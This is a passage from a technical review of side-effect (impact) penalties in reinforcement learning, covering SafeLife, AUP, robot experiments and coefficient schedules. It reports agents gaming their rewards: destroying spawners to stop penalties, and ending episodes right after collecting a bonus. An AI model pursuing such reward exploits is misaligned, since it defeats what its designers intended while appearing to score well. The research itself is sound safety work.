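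The agent can move, do nothing, or add or remove a living cell next to it. In *creation* tasks it earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue square. In *removal* tasks it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if its work comes undone, and it gets 1 point for reaching the level's exit. In *navigation* tasks, the exit is the only reward. Green patterns lie in the agent's way and have no effect on its reward, so disturbing them is a side effect. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

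In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, which they compared with the gridworlds from their earlier work. The gridworlds had dozens of states, no random events, a few fixed layouts and one immediate side effect per level. SafeLife has random events, computer-generated levels and many possible side effects, some of them delayed. It also has far more states than the billions they mention. A standard 26-by-26 test level would have about 10^203 arrangements even if each cell could only be alive or dead.

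Numbers like these rule out the reachability table that Krakovna and colleagues used, because it needs an entry for every pair of states. Wainwright and Eckersley add that in levels with spawners, nearly every state the agent visits is unique. The agent can almost never return to a state it left, so a measure based on exact return would count almost everything as irreversible.

To measure side effects, SafeLife keeps running each level for 1,000 steps after the episode ends. It does the same with a copy of the level in which the agent never acted, then calculates how far living cells would have to move to turn the average arrangement in one into the average arrangement in the other. A score of 0 means no lasting disturbance. Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing. A penalty used in training has to treat cells of all colors alike, because a real-world designer would not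 know in advance which changes matter.

### A penalty for every changed cell

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents that lost λ points for each cell that changed from its starting value and regained them if the cell changed back. The agent's own cell and its goals were exempt. The researchers raised the penalty slowly to its full value during training and did not test a constant penalty for comparison.

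The table gives their results for levels without spawners, averaged over 100 test levels. "Done" is the share of the task the agent completed, and "damage" is the disturbance to green patterns as a share of the maximum possible.

| Final λ | Creation: done | Creation: damage | Removal: done | Removal: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
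| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley considered a penalty weight of λ = 1 a good compromise for both tasks, although they said the agents' safety was still quite poor. Compared with no penalty, this weight reduced damage by 40% in the creation task and 30% in the removal task, but the agents completed about a tenth less of each task. They report that agents tended toward inaction when λ was above 1.

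In removal tasks, the agents were only partly inactive. With λ = 2, they still removed about half of the red cells, and episodes averaged 562 steps out of a maximum of about 1,000, with a very wide spread. They probably finished some levels quickly and got stuck in others, perhaps because green patterns surround the red cells in only some levels. If an agent has to disturb one green cell for each red cell it removes, the penalty cancels the reward at λ = 1. But a new cell in a creation task earns three times as much reward, and performance there also fell between λ = 1 and λ = 1.5, so this can't fully explain the drop.

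Spawners made the penalty much less useful. The next table shows disturbance to green and yellow patterns separately. Because yellow cells appear at random, even an agent that leaves them alone scores about 0.1 for yellow.

| Task | Final λ | Done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Creation | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Creation | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
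| Creation | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removal | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the removal task with λ = 0.5, the agent spared a few green patterns but destroyed nearly all the yellow ones. It did this because the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline. Each new yellow cell differs from that state, so the agent loses points for it even though a spawner made it. Destroying the spawner changes one cell and stops the losses. Agents interfered in the same way in the gridworld where they took sushi off a conveyor belt, but here the agent did far more damage with the penalty than without it.

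The agent reached the exit in 64% of navigation attempts without a penalty, but in only 6.7% with a mild penalty of λ = 0.1 and 3.4% with λ = 0.2. Green damage did not fall, going from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 0.2. Navigation levels are full of oscillating and random patterns, so cells keep changing whatever the agent does. Reaching the exit earns 1 point, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty for ten changed cells cancels it.

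The way Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents may have made this worse. They treated the levels as one continuous task, so reaching the exit put the agent into a new level. If that level had moving patterns, the agent then received a burst of penalties, which Wainwright and Eckersley say discouraged agents from starting new levels. They also note that their navigation agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops, so the task was already hard for them.

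### When no coefficient gives a good balance

In October 2020, the nonprofit Partnership on AI launched a public SafeLife leaderboard with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page defines a single score for it:

score = 75 × (share of reward earned) + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × (share of patterns disturbed)

A perfect agent scores close to 100. People with some practice score in the low to mid 90s, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. In Weights & Biases' first runs, without tuning, a creation agent earned about 0.3 of the reward and took about 800 steps per level. Such an agent gets 27.5 points from the first two terms, but the damage penalty is heavy enough to push its score below zero if it disturbs more than 14% of the patterns.

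Weights & Biases then published sweeps over the penalty coefficient, all on levels with random patterns. In the creation task, agents could earn a fairly high reward or do little damage, but never both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, so by this measure doing nothing was better.

Removal was easier, and most agents scored well above zero. The coefficient λ hardly mattered below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly and damage rose, falling to almost nothing only after performance had collapsed. A designer who raised λ gradually would see no benefit for a long time, and the first visible effect would be a less useful agent that was no safer.

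The door-and-vase example began with a workable range, but the removal sweep had none, at least for this penalty and training method, so a finer search would not have helped. Weights & Biases concluded that designers need new training techniques for tasks like this one.

The 0.35 here and the 1.0 that Wainwright and Eckersley preferred are not comparable, since the two setups may differ, but the scoring formula can be used for a rough check of their earlier results. On levels without spawners, their creation agents would score −21 with no penalty, −5 with λ = 1 and −6 with λ = 1.5. Their removal agents would score 26, 36 and 24 at the same settings. So λ = 1 scores best in both tasks, but creation is still worse than doing nothing. That last result depends on the weight of 200 for damage. With a weight of 175, the creation agent with λ = 1 would score just above zero.

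Weights & Biases varied both the discount factor γ and the penalty in navigation tasks. In creation tasks they had kept γ at 0.97, because an agent that is still learning often destroys its own new patterns soon after making them. Suppose an agent earns 3 points for a new cell and loses them 30 steps later. With γ = 0.97, the loss is discounted to 1.2 points, so making the cell is worth 1.8 points. With γ = 0.999, making the cell is worth only 0.09 points, so the agent has little reason to build anything even without an impact penalty.

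The penalty coefficient had a large effect on navigation scores, while the discount factor had little. Larger penalties reduced damage in this sweep, but damage stayed high. No agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns, which soon recover, and avoid the fragile green ones. A penalty that counts changed cells does little to help the agent learn this distinction, because both kinds of pattern change in much the same way at the moment of contact.

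### AUP with one learned goal

Turner and colleagues couldn't simply reuse the gridworld version of AUP, in which each random auxiliary goal assigned a reward to every state. They trained their SafeLife agents in three phases:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random while the program collected images of the game. A neural network then learned to compress each image into a single number from which it could roughly rebuild the image.
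2. That number became the reward for one auxiliary goal. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The second network no longer changed, and λ rose in a straight line from 0.001 to 0.1.

The auxiliary goal has no obvious meaning. It contains no information about green cells, and nobody chose it to protect them. Learning the goal's values first avoids one problem from the gridworlds, where an untrained AUP agent could break things without penalty because all its auxiliary values were zero.

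The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm for the same total number of steps, with no penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Damage compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy levels | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removal, easy levels | About the same | About 75% |
| Creation, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The best results came from creation with spawners, one of the harder tasks. The researchers also tested a penalty for any change from the starting state, much like the one Wainwright and Eckersley used. On the same task, agents trained with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP instead compares the agent's action with a no-op, so yellow cells that would have appeared anyway do not count against the agent.

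On levels without spawners, the simple penalty was competitive. It did less damage than AUP in removal and in creation with more green cells, but it earned less reward. When nothing in a level moves by itself, counting changed cells is close to counting disturbed green cells, which is what SafeLife measures. These levels therefore favor the simple penalty, and they cannot show AUP's main advantage, its light penalty for reversible changes.

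Wainwright and Eckersley had found that a penalty almost always reduced performance, but AUP matched or beat the unpenalized agent on three of four tasks. Turner and colleagues point out that a penalty can't raise the task reward of an agent that already follows the best policy, but it can change how quickly an imperfect agent learns. On the easy creation levels, the AUP agent caught up with the unpenalized one by step 2.5 million despite starting 1.1 million steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent toward useful behavior, though they don't settle the question.

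The agents trained on sets of only eight levels, and the main comparison tested them on those same levels. Results varied a lot between sets. In a separate sweep on easy creation levels, the default settings left just over half of the damage instead of 28%. That sweep also included agents that saw a new level in every episode. These agents still did less damage with AUP than with no penalty, and with a richer image encoding there were signs that they did so without losing reward. A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues considered it a proof of concept that AUP can scale up rather than a thorough comparison with other methods.

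### Which gridworld settings carried over

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easy creation levels and then used them for all four tasks. A final λ of 0.1 worked reasonably well across several kinds of SafeLife level, as 0.67 had across five gridworlds. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the gridworld version divided the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals after a no-op, while the SafeLife version divided it only by the number of goals.

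Suppose one auxiliary goal is worth 10 to the agent after a no-op and 8 after it breaks a pattern. In the gridworld version the penalty is 0.67 × 2/10, or about 0.13. In the SafeLife version it is 0.1 × 2, or 0.20, so the lower coefficient gives the larger penalty. If the goal's rewards were ten times as large, the gridworld penalty would stay the same and the SafeLife penalty would rise to 2.0.

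The network that compresses the images produces numbers on an arbitrary scale, and Turner and colleagues mention in an appendix that the auxiliary reward is not comparable between training runs. The same λ could therefore have given a mild penalty in one run and a harsh one in another, which may account for some of the variation in their results. They did not test whether the gridworld scaling would have reduced that variation.

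Too large a coefficient was also a problem in the larger environment. On easy creation levels, Turner and colleagues tried final coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and eventually stopped moving at higher values. In the submitted version of the paper, a larger coefficient sometimes coincided with more damage, which surprised one reviewer.

The sweep does not show whether the agents froze because the final coefficient, λ, was too high or because it rose too fast. All four settings took the same 3.9 million steps to reach their final value. With a final value of 5, λ passed 0.1 after only about 77,000 steps, when the agent had barely begun to learn the task, while an unpenalized agent needed about 2 million steps to learn it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may choose inaction if a large penalty leaves it no time to adapt its behavior. Separating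 the two explanations would require training an agent fully at a low λ and then raising λ slowly to 5.

Adding auxiliary goals helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife a single goal worked well and agents with four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that breaking things tends to lower the agent's prospects for most goals at once, so one goal can stand in for many. That would explain why one goal was enough, but not why agents with more did worse, which Turner lists as an open question in a later post on the work.

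The test may not have given the agent truly different goals. According to the paper, the researchers varied the number of goals while still compressing each image into one number. Every goal then had to be that number or a multiple of it, so eight goals would have been eight separately trained estimates of the same thing. The researchers also tried richer codes of up to 64 numbers, which allow different goals, and damage mostly increased. But goals based on richer codes were harder to learn, so the penalty was probably less accurate. The SafeLife results therefore suggest that a goal has to be easy enough to learn, but they give little reason to think that varied goals are useless.

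### Other tests since 2020

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) used a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.3 as a baseline on four SafeLife tasks. The baseline did reasonably well on three. On the fourth, removal in levels that change by themselves, the agent caused little damage because it did very little, and it failed the task. A coefficient that works on one task can therefore fail on another, even in the same environment with the same reward scale.

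Miret and colleagues replace the penalty with a second agent that learns only to avoid side effects. The main agent incurs a loss for choosing differently from this safe agent. A single weight for the loss worked on all four tasks, and a safe agent trained on one task could guide a main agent on another. They still report that results for both methods depended strongly on the coefficient, and they used the values they judged best.

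SafeLife seems to have attracted little work after that. Partnership on AI lists two posts about it, from December 2019 and October 2020. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) went back to gridworlds for its experiments with AUP because they are small enough to calculate the best possible behavior exactly. Results may not carry over even from one gridworld to another. *ROSARL* (2023) compared three slip probabilities in a gridworld with lava, where the agent sometimes slips, and its method learned a larger penalty for entering the lava as slipping became more likely.

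The best later evidence comes from a simulated household robot. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a robot with an arm to pick up an object in a kitchen and carry it somewhere else, using only its own camera. They tested it in rooms and with objects it had not seen in training. Without a penalty, their improved robot succeeded in 82.7% of attempts, but it succeeded without leaving something else out of place in only 35.5%.

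They then added a penalty of 15 times the total distance of other objects from their starting positions. As in SafeLife, the robot recovered the lost points if it put the objects back. When the penalty applied from the start of training, 16 of 20 runs ended with a success rate below 10%. In these failed runs, the robots still picked up the target object in 94% of episodes, which earned a bonus, but then ended the episode about seven steps later, although they had 200 steps available. Stopping there let them keep the bonus and avoid any penalty for bumping into things on the way.

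Robots could still do the task at this penalty coefficient if they had learned it first. When Ni and colleagues trained robots without the penalty and then added it at the same strength, the robots succeeded 80.1% of the time, and 46.5% of the time without disturbing anything. Most robots trained with the penalty from the start did not learn the task, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the early penalty discouraged exploration. Their experiment shows the freeze in a much more realistic setting than a gridworld, but it measured only moved objects and did not test AUP or relative reachability.

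### What these agents had instead of a novelty bonus

None of the SafeLife agents had a novelty bonus. Turner and colleagues relied on random actions in the first phase, and their learning algorithm also gave agents a small incentive to keep their choices unpredictable. Unlike a novelty bonus, that incentive does not fade as states become familiar.

Creation and removal also give frequent rewards. Wainwright and Eckersley note that even a random agent can complete a removal task given enough time. An agent that freezes there has probably already found some reward and lost more to the penalty, whereas the frozen agents in MysteryPath may never have found the goal. Navigation is closer to MysteryPath because the only reward is at the exit, and it was also the task that the mildest penalties ruined. The constantly changing patterns could explain that result equally well. Training a navigation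 agent with a penalty in levels where nothing moves would help separate the two explanations.

Adding a novelty bonus to SafeLife would raise problems that don't appear in a small gridworld. An agent could collect a count-based bonus forever by waiting near a spawner, much as it could by watching static on a television. A bonus based on prediction error would fade for common patterns, but a collapsing green pattern can take shapes the agent has rarely seen, so the bonus might reward the damage that the penalty is supposed to prevent. The size of each effect is unknown.

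The experiments also did not prevent harm during training. In Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized runs, damage was highest at first and fell by 30% to 50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. The AUP agents had no penalty for the first 1.1 million of 5 million steps, and only a very weak one for some time after. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP agents can still make damaging mistakes while they learn. One reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in a more realistic environment, where it might also be unclear which action counts as doing nothing.

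## Should the coefficient rise or fall during training?

The SafeLife experiments raised λ during training but did not show whether a gradual rise was better than a constant value. A designer could also start with a high λ and lower it, or lower λ in step with the novelty bonus. A rising λ permits damage early in training, a high starting value can freeze the agent before it learns anything, and a λ that falls with the bonus gives little protection once the bonus is gone. No experiment seems to have compared these schedules in an agent with both a novelty bonus and an impact penalty, so the evidence comes from related problems, such as training robots that lose reward for jerky movement or must limit contact with hazards.

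### Raising the penalty

If the agent learns the task first, it already has a reason to act when the penalty arrives. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this idea on simulated robots that had to complete a task while moving smoothly and efficiently. The total reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × movement reward

Raising w also shrinks the task reward, so w = 0.25 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1/3, and w = 0.75 the same as a coefficient of 3. Training started with w at 0. When the task reward levelled off, the program raised w to its final value over 200,000 steps.

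With a final w of 0.25, the robots succeeded in 97.6% of attempts across four object-handling tasks, compared with 62.1% for robots trained with the full w from the start. In a navigation task, the schedule raised average success across three values of w from 52.4% to 65.8%. At w = 0.75, success in the object-handling tasks was close to zero with either method. Learning the task first therefore widened the range of workable coefficients, but the range still had an upper limit.

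The exact timing mattered less. Introducing the movement reward after only 250,000 steps worked worse than waiting longer, but better than using it from the start. Once the robots had learned the task, raising w instantly worked almost as well as raising it slowly. This suggests that a long ramp matters mainly when the agent is still learning the task while λ rises.

The schedule does not always help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) report that in earlier experiments some successful policies got worse after the penalty was added. The schedule also made no difference on tasks that the agent could not learn even without a penalty. They mention that Pathare and colleagues found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

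These experiments could safely leave out the penalty at first because a jerky movement in a simulator does no lasting harm. In a real room, leaving it out could cause damage that a designer can't accept. In the door-and-vase example, an agent with λ = 0 alternates between the door and the vase, because their bonuses fade at the same rate, and breaks 50 vases in its first 100 choices.

### Tightening a limit on harm

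Many methods for safe reinforcement learning limit the agent's total *cost* per episode, such as the time it spends in hazardous areas, instead of using a penalty coefficient. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher λ, so tightening the limit during training amounts to raising the penalty.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a loose cost limit and tightens it during training in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The limit falls linearly from 50 to 25 over 50 rounds of 30,000 steps. The researchers start with a loose limit because early cost predictions are inaccurate and may penalize the agent too much, and because the agent may otherwise settle in a safe area before it has explored enough. On the harder of two navigation tasks, robots with a constant limit of 25 earned less reward and varied more between runs. On the easier task, they mainly learned more slowly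 at first. Each result averages only three runs.

With the loose start, a robot that used its whole allowance would do 50% more harm over those 50 rounds, averaging 37.5 per episode instead of 25.

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) trains the agent with no limit in the first stage. It sets the second-stage limit based on how well the first-stage agent kept to the constraints, then lowers it to zero over later stages. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) also starts with a looser limit, because a strict one may leave the agent with too few good examples to learn from.

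A strict limit from the start may not prevent early harm. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that, in a method that adjusts λ automatically, such a limit can cause sharp spikes in cost and large swings in λ. To avoid them, the researchers start the limit at the agent's current cost and lower it smoothly.

### Starting strict

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, loosened the limit instead, raising it from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 in Safety Gym. They had noticed that lower limits usually produced smaller bursts of harm, and suggest that agents quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. This schedule gave similar rewards to the same algorithm with a constant limit, and generally less harm during training. Some early violations remained, and learning took longer because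 the agent in effect had to learn a series of safe policies.

*Safety Modulation* and Sootla and colleagues both ended at a limit of 25 on some of the same tasks, and both report an improvement. The two results are compatible because the loose start mainly raised the reward, while the strict start mainly reduced harm during training. The algorithms also differed, so the results don't establish which direction is better overall.

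Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task at every limit on the schedule. A robot with a limit of 10 can still move around and learn. But a high λ at the start of training may make every useful action worse than a no-op, and the agent then collects no data.

The effect of a temporary freeze depends on the bonus. Suppose the agent knows the impacts of the door and the vase, and λ starts at 12 and falls by 1 every 100,000 steps. With a count-based bonus, the agent opens the door once λ reaches 9, after 300,000 steps. The freeze delays the agent but doesn't reduce its bonus, because it has not visited anything.

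Suppose the designer also halves β every 100,000 steps. At 300,000 steps the bonus for the door is 0.125, while the penalty is 0.9. The bonus stays below the penalty, so the agent stays frozen until λ reaches zero at 1.2 million steps. It then starts moving, with no penalty left to protect the vase. A designer who starts with a high λ should therefore avoid a bonus that fades with time alone.

To keep a strict start from freezing the agent, designers can restrict where it acts without making action itself unattractive. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move without falling. The learning policy controlled the robot only while it stayed close to an upright posture, and a separate recovery controller took over outside that region. The region started small and grew during training. With the full method, a simulated four-legged robot fell an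 average of 866 times during training and earned a final reward of 2,698. With a standard algorithm and no recovery controller, it fell about 37,600 times and earned 259. Most of that difference may come from the controller and other parts of the method, but when the researchers compared schedules on this robot, it earned more reward with a steadily growing region than with one that stayed the same size.

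The robot could practise even while the region was small. Daneshmand and colleagues assume the designer already has a recovery controller, and an impact penalty has no equivalent. Their approach also relies on reversing a bad state before the robot falls, which would not help after a vase had broken.

### A safety signal that fades

In a driving experiment, *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) made a safety signal dominate at first and then fade. Four people drove a simulated car through a maze while a sensor recorded their pulse wave, which narrows under stress. The researchers trained a network to predict the size of this wave from the driver's view. A driving agent then earned more reward when the network predicted less stress.

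In episode N, the safety signal had a weight of 1/N and the task reward 1 − 1/N. The agent learned only from the safety signal in the first episode, but the signal's weight fell to a half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. When the task was to drive fast, episodes lasted longer than with the best constant weight, especially early in training. An episode ended when the car crashed, so longer episodes meant fewer crashes for the same driving time.

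With a constant weight that strongly favored the safety signal, the car barely moved. The rapid fade may have prevented this. The network was also trained in advance, so its signal was useful from the first episode, unlike that of an impact model that must learn from the agent's own experience.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lowering a penalty, though, because the direct penalty for a crash increased as the early warning signal faded. The task reward included a deduction of 10 for crashing, which the schedule multiplied by 1 − 1/N, so the effective deduction was zero in the first episode, 5 in the second and 9 in the tenth.

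### Lowering the penalty in step with the bonus

A designer could lower λ in proportion to the novelty bonus, so that the penalty never outweighs a useful act just because the bonus has faded. Suppose opening a door and breaking a vase earn the same novelty bonus, b, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training. As before, opening the door has an impact of 0.1 and breaking the vase has an impact of 1. Taking a shortcut through the vase also earns 0.9 more task reward than going round it. The table compares the net rewards with a constant λ of 3 and with λ = 3b.

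| Bonus (b) | Door, λ = 3 | Door, λ = 3b | Shortcut, λ = 3 | Shortcut, λ = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −1.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −1.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.14 | −1.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −2.00 | 0.70 |

With the constant coefficient, the agent stops opening the door when the bonus falls below 0.3. With the falling coefficient, it keeps opening the door, but once the bonus falls below 0.45 it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase every time, because the penalty has shrunk while the task reward is still 0.9.

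λ has to be above 0.9 + b to protect the vase and below 10b to keep the door worth opening for novelty alone. A schedule of λ = 1 + b meets both conditions until the bonus falls to about 0.11. By then λ has dropped only from 2 to 1.11, while the bonus has dropped by almost nine-tenths. Soon after that, no coefficient meets both conditions unless the agent has found a task reward behind the door. The designer also has to know in advance how much the shortcut is worth.

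*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) supports part of this argument. It studies a task with a cliff, using an entropy bonus that rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably. As the weight on this bonus grows, the bonus eventually overcomes any fixed penalty, so a larger bonus needs a larger penalty. But the smallest sufficient penalty also depends on the task reward and the discount factor, which is a reason not to lower λ all the way to zero as the bonus fades.

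Count-based bonuses cause a problem earlier in training, because they do not all fade together. If λ starts at 3 and falls in step with the bonus for the door, the door is worth 0.7/√m on the m-th opening and the vase is worth 1 − 3/√m. The agent breaks the vase on the 14th choice, before any task reward affects its decisions. With a constant λ of 3, it would have stopped after 11 openings and never broken the vase.

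### Scheduling the bonus

Designers more often schedule β than λ. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) compared constant, timed and adaptive bonus coefficients in gridworld mazes. The timed schedule lowered β to a hundredth of its starting value by the end of training. The adaptive schedule multiplied β by the ratio of the agent's latest total bonus to its past average, but never raised β above its starting value.

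The table shows how many million steps the agents needed to reach the best average reward, over three runs, on two tasks. In one task the agent crosses seven rooms to reach a goal, and in the other it finds a key and unlocks a door. The change-based bonus, from Raileanu and Rocktäschel, rewards the agent for altering its surroundings.

| Bonus | Task | Constant β | Timed | Adaptive, all history | Adaptive, recent history |
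|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Seven rooms | Over 30 | Over 30 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| Visit counts | Key | Over 30 | 22.9 | Over 30 | Over 30 |
| Prediction error | Seven rooms | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |
| Prediction error | Key | 10.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Change-based | Seven rooms | 4.0 | 3.7 | Over 30 | 3.9 |
| Change-based | Key | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Lowering β usually helped, but no schedule was best in every case. The adaptive schedule failed with the change-based bonus in the seven rooms, probably because large early bonuses kept the past average high. If the latest bonus is a fifth of that average, the schedule also cuts β to a fifth, so the weighted bonus is only 4% of what an average bonus would give at the original β. Comparing the latest bonus with the average over only the last 1,000 batches of experience solved this problem.

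Changing the bonus itself sometimes mattered more than scheduling its coefficient, β. When Andres and colleagues kept β constant but scaled the count-based bonus by visits within the current episode, the agent solved the seven rooms in 2.8 million steps and the key task in 4.0 million.

*Go Beyond Imagination* multiplies the coefficient β by a number slightly below 1 at every step. In the twelve-room maze, halving β about every 690,000 steps was too fast. Halving it about every 1.4 million steps was too slow, and the agent could take longer to settle on a good policy. The researchers used a half-life of about 870,000 steps.

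The rate that was too fast was therefore twice the rate that was too slow. The half-lives they chose for all their maze tasks ranged from about 460,000 to 14 million steps. They picked each rate so that the bonus would be close to zero by the end of training, which requires a good guess about how long training will take.

None of these experiments included an impact penalty. If λ stayed constant, the timed schedule of Andres and colleagues would increase the ratio of λ to β 100-fold by the end of training. The agent could then freeze unless it had already found the task reward. A schedule that works well for exploration alone may therefore lower β too fast once the designer adds a penalty.

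### Why the order matters

Two agents can end with the same λ but behave differently because they had different experiences during training. For example, the earlier agent, whose untrained impact model gives both the door and the vase a score of 1, never moves if λ is 2 from the start.

A second agent with the same untrained model uses λ = 0.5 for its first ten choices and λ = 2 after that. If it tries the door first, it opens the door nine times in those ten choices and breaks one vase. It has then learned the door's true impact, so it keeps using the door until the 24th opening. If it finds a task reward in that time, it may never freeze. The first agent has caused no damage but has learned nothing, and this will not change however long it stays at λ = 2.

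In theory, the schedule need not affect the final policy. *PACT* (2026), a paper on safe robot manipulation, adds a penalty in stages and limits how far each new policy moves from the last one. At each stage, the probability of an action shrinks by a factor that depends on its cost and on the added penalty. These factors multiply, so four stages with a quarter of the penalty each give the same final policy as one stage with all of it. This holds only if training finds the exact best policy at every stage, which a frozen agent cannot do for actions it has never tried.

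A language-model experiment shows how practice can depart from such a result. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on a learned estimate of what people prefer, often with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares lowering this penalty in stages with keeping it constant while replacing the reference model with the latest one. Both methods would reach the same policy if every stage trained fully. Lowering the penalty beat a constant penalty with a fixed reference, but replacing the reference did better still. The researchers think replacing the reference worked best because it kept each new model close to the good policies training had already found.

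For the robots with a movement penalty, the benefit of an easy start came mainly from what the networks had learned. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues erased either the networks or the stored experience when they introduced the penalty. Erasing the networks removed much of the benefit, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. In the 2026 experiments, where the penalty rose gradually, robots with erased networks were unstable for a while but recovered. They may have had time to relearn the task while the penalty was still small.

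## Can feedback set the coefficients?

A schedule changes a coefficient at times the designer chose before training, regardless of what the agent is doing. With feedback, the training program measures how much harm the agent is causing and adjusts λ in response. This can end a freeze and keep average harm close to a chosen limit, but the agent usually has to cause some harm before λ rises.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may earn more overall by driving recklessly. With feedback, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

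### A limit instead of a coefficient

Researchers call this *constrained reinforcement learning*. The designer sets a limit, d, on the agent's average cost per episode, where the cost can be any measure of harm, such as an impact score. The penalty coefficient λ is then the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, and the training program looks for the solution to

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: J_r − λ(J_c − d)

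where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. In the simplest method, the program alternates between improving the policy and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, falls while it is below, and never becomes negative.

For example, the shortcut through the vase earns 0.9 more than the way round and has an impact of 1. The impact limit is 0.2 per episode, and η is 0.1. λ starts at zero, and the program updates it after every episode. Breaking the vase adds 0.08 to λ, and going round subtracts 0.02.

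| Episode | λ before | Agent's choice | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Breaks the vase | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | Breaks the vase | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.88 | Breaks the vase | 0.96 |
| 13 | 0.96 | Goes round | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.90 | Goes round | 0.88 |
| 17 | 0.88 | Breaks the vase | 0.96 |

After the first twelve breakages, the agent breaks one vase every five episodes, so its average impact is exactly 0.2. A constant λ of 1 would have protected every vase. But when the agent breaks nothing, its impact is below the limit, so the feedback rule keeps lowering λ until the agent breaks enough vases to reach the limit.

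The same property ends a freeze, because an agent that does nothing has no impact, so λ falls until some action is worth taking. In the door-and-vase example, an agent with a constant λ of 3 stops after 11 openings and never breaks a vase. If the program instead starts λ at 3 and updates it after every choice, with the same limit and step size, the agent sometimes pauses but keeps returning to the door. After 87 openings, λ has dropped to 0.99, and the agent breaks a vase on its 145th choice.

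Opening the door uses only half of the limit, so λ keeps falling even while the agent behaves well. A tighter limit would delay the damage, but by the hundredth opening there is no suitable λ for feedback to find. Any λ low enough to make the door worth opening for its novelty is too low to keep the vase safe. A limit on total impact also counts ten opened doors the same as one broken vase.

### Why the coefficient overshoots

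In these examples the agent reacts to a new λ immediately, but a neural network needs many updates to change its behavior, and this delay makes λ swing too far in both directions. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is in effect a running sum of past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the agent keeps growing more cautious than it needs to be. Then λ falls for too long, and the cost rises past the limit again.

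Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. With an impact penalty, a large swing could make the agent reckless while λ is still too low, then freeze it until λ comes back down. In their experiments, a larger step size made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward, apparently because λ was jumping between extremes.

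Their remedy comes from engineering, where *PID controllers* (proportional, integral, derivative) keep quantities such as temperature close to a target. The new rule is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

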